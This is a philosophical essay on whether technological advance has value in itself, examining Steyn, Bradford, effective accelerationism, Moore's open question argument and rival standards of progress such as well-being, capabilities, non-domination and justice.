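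Steyn gives two examples of things that people admire without using. Rube Goldberg machines perform simple tasks through absurdly long chains of steps, and enthusiasts hold a competition for them every year. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is more than 800 metres tall, and it impresses people who will never visit it. He admits that neither gives people any meaningful new liberty, so their appeal can be explained by credit for the builders but not by his first argument.

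Neither example gives the weak claim much support, because neither is much of an advance. A Rube Goldberg machine does nothing that a person couldn't do more easily by hand. Steyn himself says that the tower needed knowledge not hugely different from what went into shorter buildings, and that engineers already seem to know how to build higher. An advance can also involve very little achievement. A chemist who knocks one jar into another and finds that she has a better glue has made a real advance, mostly by luck. Bradford similarly says in Examining Ethics' podcast *Achievement Matters with Gwen Bradford* (2017) that someone who digs where a Ouija board and a dowsing wand lead them, and happens to strike treasure, has been very lucky and has achieved nothing.

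Steyn notices that he has defended the value of producing technology, not the value of technology itself. He doesn't think this matters much, partly because both values lead people to want more technology produced. But they can also lead people to want different things, because producing a device is hard and using it usually makes something easier.

Bradford holds that achievements are better, other things being equal, the more effort they take. In *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, a review of her book, Hassan (2015) retells her example of two novelists who write equally good novels. One works in ordinary circumstances, while the other loses his house, his dog and his wife, and writes through a severe depression. Bradford thinks the second novelist's achievement is better. In the podcast, she even accepts that cleaning a bath with a toothbrush has some value as an achievement, though its unpleasantness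 makes it less valuable. Hassan suspects that only difficulties belonging to the task itself count for much. Weightlifters, for example, make their sport harder by adding weight to the bar, not by numbing their fingers.

On either view, someone who cares about achievement has reason to regret many inventions. Hassan reports Bradford's point that, for mountaineers, being at the top is worth nothing in itself and the value lies in the climb. A helicopter that lands people on the summit is an advance in transport, but its passengers achieve nothing by getting there. Ready meals have spared people the cooking that Steyn praises, and he observes that people can now live without exercising any technological skill, since a minority of experts make things for everybody else. The receiver, too, spares the stalker weeks of driving around. If effort gives an achievement its value, he achieves less with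 the receiver than he would have without it.

### Achievements with evil ends

Suppose the engineer in the last section had accepted the stalker's commission and, after a year's work, solved a very hard problem to make the receiver. Bradford has thought about such cases at length, and von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) follows her reasoning step by step.

She first asks whether an evil deed can be an achievement. An art heist clearly can, and she finds no way to rule out the great evils without also ruling out the heist. She thinks achievements are valuable because people exercise two central human capacities in them, reason and the will, and people who carry out difficult evil plans exercise both. She therefore seems committed to finding some value in evil achievements too.

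One solution is to say that an achievement has value only if its product isn't evil. Bradford rejects this as "schoolmarmish", because an elaborate practical joke that did slight harm would then have no value as an achievement. Another is to let the badness of the product outweigh the goodness of the process. But then an atrocity could be good on balance if it were difficult enough, which she can't accept. Pursuing an evil aim is also a vice, so she considers counting the badness of the vice as well. Atrocities that were good on balance would then be extremely rare, but still possible.

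She concludes that the achievement is an organic unity in Moore's sense. The process keeps its positive value and the product its negative value, and the vice adds further negative value to their combination. She reaches a similar view in a separate chapter, *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion*, on Thomas Hurka's principle that pursuing a good is good and pursuing an evil is evil. This is in tension with the idea that even the pursuit of an evil goal has value as an achievement, and she argues that the principle is best understood as a case of organic unity.

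Von Kriegstein is not persuaded that this solves the problem. Bradford still has to allow that an evil achievement could be good overall, which she calls the "one funny bullet to bite", and he wonders why she worked so hard to avoid similar conclusions earlier. The objection is serious, because a theory has gone wrong if it implies that a massacre could improve the world by being hard enough to carry out. Someone who shares Bradford's affection for practical jokes might do better to say that an achievement loses value as its aim gets worse, until none is left. It would be hard to say exactly where that happens, but the prank would keep some value and the massacre would have none.

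If Bradford is right, though, the engineer's year of work makes the world better in one respect. This is easier to believe of her work than of the stalker's new power, because most of us can admire skill in someone whose purpose we hate. But the good lies in her use of reason and will, and she would have used them as fully on the surgeon's painless stitch. Her achievement would also have been the same if, without her knowledge, another firm had already been selling an identical receiver, but there would have been no advance.

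Steyn stresses that most technological achievements belong to many people, and he cites the mathematicians in the film *Hidden Figures*, whose work helped to launch an American rocket. This makes it even harder to count the achievement behind the stalker's receiver in the receiver's favor. Much of the skill in it belongs to generations of radio engineers who never heard of the stalker, and their work would be just as much of an achievement if nobody had built the receiver.

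More recently Bradford has turned from achievements to objects. *Evil Artifacts and Extrinsic Value with Gwen Bradford* (2025), Western University's announcement of a talk, mentions medieval torture devices and Nazi memorabilia. She proposes that familiar goods and bads outside such an object can give it intrinsic value, both positive and negative. A thumbscrew in a museum might then matter for its own sake, perhaps because of the people who suffered in it. But a crude thumbscrew with the same history would matter as much as an ingenious one, so this value does not depend on how advanced the device is.

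### Knowledge, beauty and originality

Defenders of the weak claim may say that the good of an advance lies in the knowledge behind it. Steyn thinks this misses something. He imagines that NASA's scientists had worked out everything about spaceflight and confirmed it with excellent computer simulations, but had never built the rocket. He thinks the world would have been a good deal less valuable, even though they would have had the knowledge. Whether or not he is right, his example shows that people can have the knowledge without the device. If the engineer learned something worth knowing while she designed the receiver, she would still know it after locking the plans in a drawer.

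Beauty looks more promising because it belongs to the device, but although some advances are beautiful, being an advance does not make them so. Steyn admires the way a soft-close kitchen cabinet shuts. He follows the philosopher Nick Zangwill, who holds that depicting a flower does not make a painting beautiful, although the way it depicts the flower may be beautiful. Similarly, Steyn says, having doors that close does not make a cabinet beautiful, but the way they close may be beautiful. So a device can work better than any before it without being beautiful.

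He also suggests originality and flair, which the philosopher Berys Gaut includes in his definition of creativity. Philosophers disagree about whether a murder plot can be creative. David Novitz wanted to exclude such cases, while David Cropley and his colleagues accept them as "dark creativity". Steyn agrees with Cropley. He holds that creativity has intrinsic value even when it serves an evil end, because other things can outweigh that value. He would presumably say the same of the receiver. But this is again praise for how the engineer worked, and she could earn the same praise for an original poem.

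### What people say they value

Steyn also surveyed 1,000 people in the United Kingdom to find out whether ordinary people value technology for its own sake. He used an online company and a convenience sample, not a representative one. People rated their agreement with 19 statements on a seven-point scale. Steyn took eleven statements from an established survey of economic and social attitudes and wrote eight himself. Three of his were about nature, three were about technology and two compared nature with technology. For one of these two, people judged whether taxpayers' money would be better spent on wildlife conservation than on new feats of technology, assuming equal benefits to humans.

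In the technology statements, people could agree that they loved technology, that we should develop it to enhance human bodies and minds, and that humanity is better off in the modern industrial world than ever before. Steyn expected people who loved technology to care less about nature, which would put the two attitudes at opposite ends of one scale. He tested this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which statements people tend to answer alike, and found that the two attitudes were separate. The answers about nature and the answers to the two forced choices together formed a fairly consistent group, scoring 0.72 on a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1. The answers about technology formed a second group and scored only 0.51.

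Steyn suspects he failed to isolate the attitude he was looking for. People may call themselves technology-lovers because they like what solar panels do. The statement about the industrial world is even less suited to isolating that attitude, since anyone who believes the tendency claim will agree with it, including someone who cares only about health and poverty.

He then put the same eight statements to 26 British government officials and asked them to explain their answers. They gave 208 answers, and he judged that only 65 of them expressed the view that something was good or bad in itself. Nine officials seemed to him to value technology in itself when they said how far they were technology-lovers. Some of the nine are doubtful cases. One confessed to "a naive belief in technological progress", which could easily be a belief about technology's effects. Another, an economist, praised technology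 as a means, explaining that growth depends on better technology and that people who expect a better future are less willing to upset their institutions. A different official, asked to assume that the benefits to humans were equal, could see no reason to invent new technologies "for the sake of it".

So Steyn has little evidence that the British value technology for its own sake. Even overwhelming evidence would not settle whether technology has such value, because people can be devoted to a thing, as the roboticists were to their humanoid robot, and be wrong about its value. Steyn reasonably treats people's intuitions as one piece of evidence for a theory among others. But the intuitions have to be about the right question, and he did not ask anyone about a device that does nothing except help a stalker. Someone thinking of heart monitors can call herself a technology-lover and still see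 nothing good in the stalker's receiver.

Steyn also does not let public opinion decide whether nature is good in itself. His respondents loved nature more consistently than they loved technology, and he judged that 14 of the 26 officials spoke of nature as good in itself. He still rejects the view that nature has intrinsic value.

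## Can nature or history supply the standard?

People can be wrong about what is valuable, so some defenders of technology want a standard that does not depend on anyone's feelings, and they look for it in the direction the world is already moving. They argue that if nature or history leads to ever greater technical power, we should count greater power as better.

### The "will of the universe"

The boldest recent version comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement named in reply to effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who posts as "Beff Jezos". Fortune (2023) summed up the movement's ethics as the view that the only justifiable course is to advance technology, almost regardless of the consequences. Andreessen's list of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism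 begins with Verdon's account.

The founders set out their reasoning in 2022 in a list of points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It has four main steps:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (roughly, energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). The founders base this on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation".
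2. Life is matter that does this well. Organisms that copy themselves use up more energy, and intelligent ones find it faster. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale.
3. So the universe "favors" bigger and smarter civilisations, which capture more free energy.
4. So we should speed the process up, and follow the "will of the universe".

Even if the physics is right, the first three steps describe what tends to happen, and only the fourth is about what people should do. The word "favors" obscures this difference. In the third step it means "makes more probable", as the founders explain in brackets. A loaded die favours sixes in that sense, but that doesn't make six better than five. By the fourth step, the word suggests that the universe wants something. The founders put "will of the universe" in quotation marks, so they probably don't think it has a mind. But without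 a mind it has no wishes for us to follow, and even if it had wishes, we would still need to know whether they were good.

The founders also change terms when they move from physics to the movement's aim. They first write of matter converting free energy to entropy, then of civilisations converting it to "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, but "utility" means usefulness to somebody, and nothing in the physics shows that a process that produces more entropy will also produce more utility. A forest fire, for example, turns a great deal of free energy into entropy but usually does little that is useful to anyone.

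In 2026 Verdon went further, telling the physicist Stephen Hsu on Hsu's podcast that e/acc is a framework for describing what is good and moral, built up from physics. Its measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they capture and use. He prefers this to pleasure and pain, which he regards as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. Pain, for instance, is a sign that the organism may die.

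He fairly objects to treating pleasure as the only good, since someone who did so might choose a life of drugs and virtual reality. But a person can share that objection and value friendship or knowledge rather than energy. If pain matters only as a warning, it is also hard to explain why a nurse should give morphine to a man who will die tonight. The morphine does him good, even though it doesn't lengthen his life or add to the energy that civilisation captures, and his pain has nothing left to warn him about.

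### "Growth is progress"

Andreessen's manifesto, which is less exotic, says in one sentence that growth is progress and that it leads to vitality, more life, more knowledge and higher well-being. These are different claims. If growth is progress, a country whose output rises is making progress by definition, whatever happens to its people. But we can check whether growth leads to well-being by looking at people's lives.

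Andreessen asserts that using more energy is good in itself, but he argues only that it is good for people. Without energy, he says, people have darkness, starvation and pain, and with it they have light, safety and warmth. He wants to bring everyone up to the energy consumption of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. Readers who agree with him about starvation and warmth are judging energy by what it does for people, so they have not agreed that using more of it would be good if it helped no one.

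He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. This finding is relevant to whether inventors take an unfair share, but it does not show that value measured in money is always a benefit. If the stalker would have paid far more for his receiver than the shop charged, the difference counts towards society's share. Somebody has to decide to subtract the woman's suffering, and growth alone gives no reason to do so.

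Elsewhere Andreessen writes that he believes in competition because he believes in evolution. Many people reasoned similarly in the nineteenth century, when Darwin's theory was new.

### Spencer and the more evolved

The most famous of them was the English philosopher Herbert Spencer. Moore examined his *Data of Ethics* in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Spencer held that as conduct evolves, people become less warlike and more industrial, and cooperate instead of injuring one another. He concluded that conduct gains "ethical sanction" to the extent that it develops in this way. Moore objected that Spencer had argued at length that some conduct is more evolved and then claimed to have shown that it was better, apparently without noticing that he had skipped the most important step. The founders of e/acc skip the same step when they go from what the universe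 favours to what we should do.

Darwin's theory could not supply a standard of value. It explains why some kinds of creature survive and others die out, and Moore pointed out that "the fittest" are merely those fittest to survive. If the earth cooled, a species that we think far lower than ourselves might outlive us. The founders of e/acc rely on the statistician Ronald Fisher's later theorem that a population's average fitness changes faster the more its members differ in fitness. They use it to argue for market competition and against heavy regulation. But fitness in biology means leaving descendants, and its nearest equivalent in a market is staying in business and growing, which a firm that sells addictive drugs can do very well.

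Moore added that this was not Spencer's main view. Spencer also wrote that life is good or bad depending on whether it brings a surplus of agreeable feeling. On that view, evolved conduct is better only because it is more pleasant, and the direction of evolution is at most a sign of where to find pleasure.

Spencer thought that more life is better so long as life is pleasant on balance. Moore also objected that a small amount of intensely enjoyable life might contain more pleasure than a vast amount that is barely worth living, so someone who cares only about pleasure should sometimes prefer less life. Andreessen faces a similar choice when he hopes for both "expansion of life" and "higher well being", and for a population of 50 billion or more. If 50 billion people would each live somewhat worse than people do now, he would have to decide which of the two he cared about more. Saying that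 growth is progress would not settle this, because he expects both from growth.

### The open question

Someone might try to supply the missing step by defining "good" as "more evolved" or "capturing more free energy". Moore's best-known argument is against definitions like these. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he claimed that however we define "good", we can still sensibly ask whether something that fits the definition is good. His example was the definition of "good" as what we desire to desire. A person may be sure that she desires to desire something and still wonder whether it is good.

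Anyone who understands the question "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" already knows the answer. "This civilisation captures more free energy, but is it better?" is a real question, and people who agree about the energy can still answer it differently. Philosophers call this the open question argument.

Verdon's own analogy gives him a reason not to rely on a definition. He compares people who accuse him of neglecting human concerns to those who berated Galileo for moving the earth from the centre of things. Galileo's supporters defended a discovery about the sky without redefining "earth". If "good" simply meant "capturing more free energy", Verdon would have discovered nothing, and he and the effective altruists would not disagree, because they would mean different things by the word.

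The argument proves less than Moore thought. He conceded that the things we desire to desire may in fact always be good, and an accelerationist can similarly say that energy capture is always good, although "good" and "energy capture" differ in meaning. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* presents Moore's argument as relying on the premise that if moral words have no definitions in natural terms, then moral properties are not natural properties. Many philosophers reject that premise, and water is a standard comparison. People who understood the word "water" could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, but water was H2O all along. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even if the word "good" cannot be defined in natural terms.

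Moore's defenders answer that value differs from water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit argued that our idea of water has a gap in it. Water is whatever makes the stuff in lakes and rivers behave as it does, and chemists filled the gap with H2O. Parfit thought that the idea of goodness has no such gap. Philosophers have reached no consensus on this. Moore later admitted that his first presentation of the argument had many flaws, though he still believed its conclusion.

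We can judge technology without settling whether goodness could turn out to be energy capture. Even if it could, somebody would have to show that it is, as chemists showed what water is by examining it. A proposal that water was alcohol would have failed because it didn't fit the samples. In the same way, a proposal about goodness has to fit the cases in which we are surest what is good and what is bad. The founders of e/acc offer evidence about which arrangements of matter are probable, which doesn't show that their measure fits those cases. It already fits the case of the dying man's morphine poorly, and it fits some others far worse.

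### Trends that lead to atrocity

Suppose a civilisation could capture more energy by working millions of people to death in mines than by any humane method. If the direction of nature decides what is good, and that direction leads to the mines, then working people to death in them is good. Most people would reject the standard rather than accept that conclusion.

Moore also mentions a historical case. People took the survival of the "higher races" and the decline of the North American Indians as examples of evolution from lower to higher. He comments that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

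An accelerationist might say that atrocities are wasteful, or that they are setbacks in a process that improves things over time. Verdon told Hsu that things tend to get better on a long enough timescale, with some fluctuations. But the conquest of North America was not a fluctuation, because the society the settlers built captures vastly more energy than the societies it displaced. And even if every massacre did slow the growth of energy use, that would be a strange reason to condemn it.

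Verdon could accept the result and say that the mines would be good if they captured more energy. That would be consistent, but he does not seem willing to do it. He describes a future in which a world government uses a single powerful AI to control the population, and says he would rather die than let it happen. One of his reasons is that it would stifle progress. His other reason, that "it's no way to live", is much better. It has nothing to do with thermodynamics, and it would still hold if a controlled population built solar collectors faster than a free one.

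### Is resistance futile?

Another accelerationist answer is that approving or disapproving of progress makes no difference. Verdon ties progress to the second law of thermodynamics and says that nobody can stop it. His slogan is "accelerate or die". When Hsu asks him to imagine one region slowing AI down while another races ahead, they agree that the first would become irrelevant. Andreessen similarly writes that societies, like sharks, must grow or die.

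This is weaker than it sounds, even as a prediction. The founders' notes claimed only that some futures are more probable than others. Moore said that evolution happened because conditions on earth were of a certain kind, and that under other conditions the same natural laws would produce decline or human extinction. Verdon's own remarks support Moore, since he calls lifelike matter "extremely rare" and "extremely precious". The laws of physics are the same on planets where nothing lives, so they alone do not make life inevitable, let alone civilisation. And if lifelike matter is precious because it is rare, its value does not come from being what the universe favours.

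If acceleration really is inevitable, though, there is no point in urging people to accelerate, and nothing to fear from those who want to slow down. Yet Verdon says he founded the movement as a counterweight to them, and warns that they could bring about a world dictatorship. He may mean that we are certain to get powerful technology but can still choose how we get it, since he also says that people can avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way. That is a sensible position, but choosing between routes requires a standard for telling better routes from worse ones, and energy growth can't be that standard because all of these routes lead to more energy.

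The same difficulty affects the debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The programme sets e/acc against "d/acc", the rival view that people should accelerate, but carefully. One question in the debate is whether anyone can steer acceleration. If nobody can, telling people to go faster is as pointless as telling them to slow down. Anyone who can steer it needs to know where to steer. Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is open and "cannot just be accepted", which is hard to reconcile with a law that fulfils itself.

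The threat in "accelerate or die" is a better argument than the prediction. If rivals will overtake anyone who holds back, each competitor has a reason to race, but it doesn't follow that the race is good. Two countries can each have sound reasons to build a new missile because the other is building one, and both can end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had. People in that position should look for an agreement, but they won't if they believe that whatever wins is best.

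### Does growth serve life?

The accelerationists' strongest answer is that growth is good for people. Verdon tells Hsu that if the world keeps accelerating, people will have very long lives and a very high quality of life, and will be able to defend themselves against asteroids. He points out that people already use AI to help solve health problems. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, with a description that mentions improving quality of life and supporting marginalised communities.

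These are good reasons to want growth if the predictions are right, and the record of past growth gives the predictions some support. But they differ in kind from the argument about the universe. People wanted long lives, health and safety before anyone measured free energy. Anyone who defends growth by pointing to these benefits is treating growth as a means and judging it by an external standard, meaning a measure of better and worse that does not refer to technical power itself. We can check this by asking whether the speaker would still favour growth if it made lives shorter and more miserable. If not, the standard is the quality of people's lives. If so, it was misleading to mention long lives in growth's defence.

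Listeners are likely to take "growth serves life" to mean that human beings will live well, but the founders say in their notes that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Verdon agrees with Hsu that capturing the energy of the sun is a different goal from making apes like us happy. Machines that felt nothing but captured all of a galaxy's energy would score very highly on the Kardashev scale. The founders say we need not worry about this because unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. But that is another prediction, and it matters only to somebody who already thinks consciousness is worth having.

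None of this means that trends are irrelevant. Moore allowed three legitimate uses for them:

- Someone may hold that evolution has in fact been an improvement, so long as they have judged the results by some other measure. They still can't assume that every change along the way was for the better.
- Someone may use a trend as a sign of what is good, if they have first worked out what is good and found that the two go together.
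- The study of evolution can show what people are able to achieve, and by what means.

Thermodynamics is useful in the last way. An engineer who understands it can calculate how much power a solar panel will yield, but somebody else has to decide whether to connect the panel to a hospital or a torture chamber.

### Inferring "good" from "inevitable"

This mistake is easier to make because many ordinary words, such as "advanced", "fit", "backward" and "higher", can either describe where something comes in a sequence or judge its worth. The founders of e/acc call the faster consumption of free energy "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking, and the qualification is soon forgotten. To check for the mistake, a reader can replace the word with "later" or "more probable" and see whether the conclusion still seems to follow.

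We can also test this reasoning on death, which nobody can prevent either. We do not infer that death is good or that doctors should hasten it. In a comment below the founders' notes, a reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body feed newer living things. An accelerationist can fairly answer that the doctor is wrong about the will of the universe, since a living woman can capture far more energy than a dead one. But even if the doctor were right, the woman would still want treatment.

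Opponents of technology argue the same way when they condemn a fertility treatment or a new crop as unnatural. Moore thought it just as fallacious to call a thing bad because it is unnatural as to call it good because it is natural. For example, spectacles are unnatural but help people see, while smallpox was natural but killed many of the people it infected.

Whether something is inevitable matters when people decide what to do. A town council that cannot stop the river from flooding should move the hospital uphill instead of spending money on a wall that will fail, but it does not need to welcome the flood.

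## Choosing a standard outside technology

A council that moves its hospital out of the way of a flood has decided that the patients matter, and that judgment does not follow from facts about the river. People who call a change "progress" make the same kind of judgment, often without noticing it.

### Better by what measure?

As von Wright (1993) argued in *The Tree of Knowledge and Other Essays*, progress is "distinctly a value notion", unlike change or growth. We can count a town's inhabitants to find out whether it has grown, but the count can't establish that it has progressed, which means that it is better than it was. Von Wright allowed that whether something is a better means to a given end is a matter of fact. We can time two trains to learn which gets people to work sooner, but we can't learn that way whether it is good for people to live so far from their work.

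He concluded that facts about literacy, sanitation and income cannot by themselves prove that modern life is an improvement. Clean water has saved a great many children, but a fall in child deaths is evidence of progress only for someone who thinks it bad when children die. Nearly everyone does, so people rarely state that premise, and it is easy to suppose that the statistics prove progress on their own.

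The premise becomes visible when people don't share it. Modernist architects wanted buildings and towns to be functional, and von Wright asked whose purposes they had in mind. A centre full of banks and public offices suits administrators and large firms. It also pushes up rents, closes small shops and drives residents to the outskirts, and some of them spend hours a day travelling back in. A planner may call the result functional and a commuter may call it a disaster, even if they agree on every fact.

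Politicians use "progress" just as loosely. Wilkinson (2025) notes in *On Progress*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in politics, that left-wing Democrats in the American Congress call themselves progressive, while a party on the Norwegian right calls itself the Progress Party. This vagueness has also done harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry, Enlightenment writers seldom discussed their criteria. They measured every civilisation by freedom alone and judged societies that cared more about honour or loyalty to be backward. Europeans later used that judgement to excuse colonial rule.

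### "Then it wasn't progress"

Believers in progress have a quick reply to examples like the stalker's receiver. If the thing is harmful, they say, it was never progress.

If progress means change for the better, then progress is good by definition, just as all widows have been married by definition. But we can't learn from this whether a new drug or drone is progress. We first have to find out whether it does good, and calling it progress then adds no information.

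The reply becomes misleading when the speaker goes on to argue that progress is good, that face recognition is progress, and that face recognition is therefore good. The first premise is safe only if "progress" means improvement, while the second seems obvious only if the word means a gain in technical power. Replacing "progress" with "change for the better" exposes the switch, because the second premise becomes "face recognition is a change for the better", which the speaker was supposed to prove.

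The reply also undermines any appeal to history. Someone who doesn't count poison gas and stalkerware as progress can't then cite the remaining inventions as evidence that progress has turned out well, just as a surgeon can't prove a perfect record by not counting fatal operations as surgery.

### How a means became an end

Some early believers in progress said what it was for. Von Wright relates that Condorcet expected progress to make citizens, and eventually nations, more equal. Condorcet and the philosopher Turgot also thought that scientific discovery and political freedom would strengthen each other. But Condorcet held that every scientific discovery benefits humanity, and someone who believes that has little reason to keep checking whether discoveries serve those ends.

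In his 1987 essay "Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?", the American historian Leo Marx argued that Thomas Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin valued new knowledge and machines as means to a political goal, a republic free of kings and aristocrats. Jefferson loved gadgets, but for years he wanted America to leave manufacturing to Europe, because he feared that people who depended on an employer would not make independent citizens. In Marx's account, people lost sight of the political goal during the nineteenth century. At the opening of a New Hampshire railway in 1847, the politician Daniel Webster presented the railway itself as proof of progress. A few writers objected, among them Henry David Thoreau, who called such inventions "improved means to an unimproved end". Marx thought that better technology could still mean progress, provided that people were willing to say what they wanted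 to progress towards. He later returned to the history of the idea in an essay whose subtitle calls technology a "hazardous concept" (Marx (2010), in *Technology*).

This history helps explain why technical power seems good even to people who can't say what it is good for. Jefferson's generation thought it good because they expected it to bring freedom, and later admirers kept thinking so without asking whether the freedom had arrived. The history does not prove Webster wrong, since a belief can be true even if people came to it by forgetting their original reasons.

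### What should the measure be?

Well-being is the obvious candidate. It explains, without appealing to technical power, why people are glad of anaesthetics and why the stalker's receiver is no improvement. But it is hard to say what well-being consists of. According to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who argues that human well-being is rising over the long term must offer an interpretation of it, which is a question about values. Turgot and Condorcet never gave a rigorous one. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought of progress as finding better ways to satisfy people's desires. On that account, the receiver counts as progress for the stalker, because he gets what he wants.

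Von Wright's criterion was how the people concerned value their situation. That respects their judgement, but they may not know what their situation is. A woman whose husband has hidden stalkerware on her phone may rate her life very highly. We could answer that privacy and honest treatment are part of a good life whether or not she notices their absence, but then we are no longer judging by her own rating. Adding up people's ratings can also hide who is harmed, since the total may rise when an invention pleases a million people slightly and ruins a few hundred.

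Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they can actually do and be, excluding trivial and bad freedoms. This standard suits technology well because the same device does different things for different people. A bicycle greatly extends what a healthy teenager can do but adds nothing for her grandmother, who can't balance on it. The standard also leaves people to choose their own lives, so we don't have to decide whether the teenager ought to enjoy cycling. But someone still has to choose which capabilities count and how to rank them. Some people also need care more than opportunities. We judge a new treatment for newborns by whether it keeps them alive and comfortable, though they can't yet choose anything.

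Judging technology by freedom from domination, the republican ideal that Pettit defends, reveals a harm that measures of happiness can easily overlook. Suppose an employer installs software that can read every message his staff send, and never uses it. The staff may be no less happy, but they now depend on his restraint. Freedom from domination fails as a complete measure of progress, however. A hermit with a burst appendix is free of domination, and someone who cared only about that freedom would see no reason to invent the operation that saves him.

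Justice, meaning a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, draws attention to the few hundred people the invention ruined. But it isn't a sufficient standard by itself either, because we need to know what is worth sharing before we can share it fairly. A disease that struck only the rich would narrow the gap between rich and poor without doing the poor any good.

Crawford's humanism is the most useful candidate for a reader who likes technology, because it holds technology to a standard it can fail to meet. In *On "techno-humanism"*, Crawford (2024) explains that he wanted the name of his philosophy to convey the value of technology and the role of human well-being as its "ultimate goal". Unlike Verdon, he doesn't rely on claims of inevitability. In the same post, he quotes himself saying that his movement sees progress as fragile and dependent on people who drive it forward.

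Crawford's standard is a version of well-being, so it raises the same questions about what well-being is. His claim that technology "ultimately" promotes human flourishing is a forecast. A reader can accept human flourishing as the measure and still find that a particular device, or even a particular decade, does badly by it. The standard also leaves out other animals. Suppose someone designs a cheaper cage for hens, so small that they can't turn round. Eggs cost less, and nobody who buys them is worse off. If only people matter, the cage is progress. The philosopher Peter Singer counts the welfare of animals too, and Dale Jamieson includes respect for animals among the things that any plausible measure of moral progress must recognise. Crawford could widen his standard to include the hens, but it would then no longer be a standard of human flourishing alone.

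None of these candidates covers everything people care about, so one option is to use them all. That would mean judging what Wilkinson calls thick progress, which is improvement all things considered. Thin progress is improvement by one value, as when a country becomes more equal. He argues that the thick idea is the one worth having, because if progress only meant becoming more equal, we could talk about equality and drop the word "progress".

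But values can conflict. Wilkinson takes this point from Isaiah Berlin, who held that full liberty and full equality cannot exist together, and that no further value lets us convert losses of one into gains of the other. Wilkinson warns against avoiding the problem by listing good things and assuming they never conflict, or by saying "all other things being equal", as Steyn does when he calls for more technology. In practice, other things seldom stay equal when a new device goes on sale.

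### Cameras on one street

Suppose that the price of a doorbell camera falls from £300 to £30. Most households on a prosperous street buy one. On the poorer estate nearby, few people can spare the money, and burglars move there. The council then considers giving every household on the estate a free camera. These are invented figures for burglaries in a year:

| | Street | Estate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
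| No cameras | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Cameras on the street only | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Cameras in both places | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Judged by total well-being, each step is an improvement. Burglaries fall by six after the first step and by another eighteen after the second. Some passers-by dislike the cameras, but suppose that the householders' relief outweighs that dislike.

Someone who judges by justice, and gives most weight to the people who are worst off, will say that the first step made things worse, because the street became safer partly by making the estate less safe. With cameras in both places, the same person will be satisfied, since everyone is safer.

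Someone who cares most about domination will rank the three situations the other way round, with no cameras best and the council's free cameras worst. A husband can now check from work when his wife leaves the house, who calls on her and when she comes back. If she is planning to leave him, he may find out before anyone else does. A landlord who installs the camera has the same power over his tenants. These powers exist even when nobody uses them, and the free cameras spread them to hundreds more homes.

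The three measures give three different rankings from the same facts, so better crime figures would not settle the dispute. Calling one camera more advanced than another does not help either, because sharper pictures help both the householder and the jealous husband.

We can sometimes rank two things even when it is hard to believe in an exchange rate between them, as with burglaries and a wife's freedom to come and go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* discusses W. D. Ross, who denied that pleasure and virtue share a scale because he thought no amount of pleasure could make up for a loss of virtue. The entry points out that he was still ranking them, with virtue always higher. A council member might similarly decide that no number of stolen bicycles justifies giving violent husbands a way to watch their wives. Another might think that view extreme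 and accept some risk in return for eighteen fewer burglaries. They disagree about how much each thing matters, and it is better for them to say so than to argue about whether cameras are "progress".

The choice of measure matters less in extreme cases. All three people would condemn the stalker's receiver and accept a painless stitch available to everyone.

### When a figure takes the standard's place

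Now suppose the council wants to show that its scheme is working. It can't easily measure whether residents are better off, so it publishes the number of cameras installed. A year later the number has doubled, officials speak of rapid progress, and the next budget pays for more cameras. Nobody has asked whether people feel safer or whether any husband is using the cameras to watch his wife.

People usually substitute output and speed for a standard of value because they are easy to measure. Von Wright described a tendency to turn questions about the value of ends into questions about the value of means, and thought it blinds people to the real issues of value. For example, a clinic might bring in scheduling software that lets each doctor see forty patients a day instead of twenty, and report that its service has doubled, although the doctors now miss illnesses they used to catch. Appointments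 were worth counting only because they usually help sick people.

We can check whether a speaker has substituted a figure for the standard by identifying what the figure is meant to indicate, then describing a case in which the figure rises and that thing gets worse. A speaker who still holds the standard will agree that this is a failure, but one who insists that forty appointments must be better than twenty is treating the figure as the standard.

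Figures are still useful, but one that is a good sign of progress in one place may be a poor sign in another. Von Wright accepted that a higher material standard of living is in most cases genuine progress, because the people who benefit value it as an improvement in their lives. He added that they may stop valuing it this way above a certain level, or when they consider its effects on the environment or the social order. An extra £1,000 a year is therefore much better evidence of progress for a family that can't afford to heat its home than for one with three cars.

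### Does the standard need a standard?

A critic may ask what makes the standard good. If it needs another standard, and that one needs another, we never reach anything good. If we can stop somewhere, the critic may ask why we can't stop at technology.

The encyclopedia entry on intrinsic value describes a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on until Z, which is good for its own sake. The earlier members are good only because of Z. A dentist's drill is good because it clears out decay, and clearing out decay is good because it stops the patient's pain. Being out of pain may help her to work, but she would want it even if she had nothing else to do that day.

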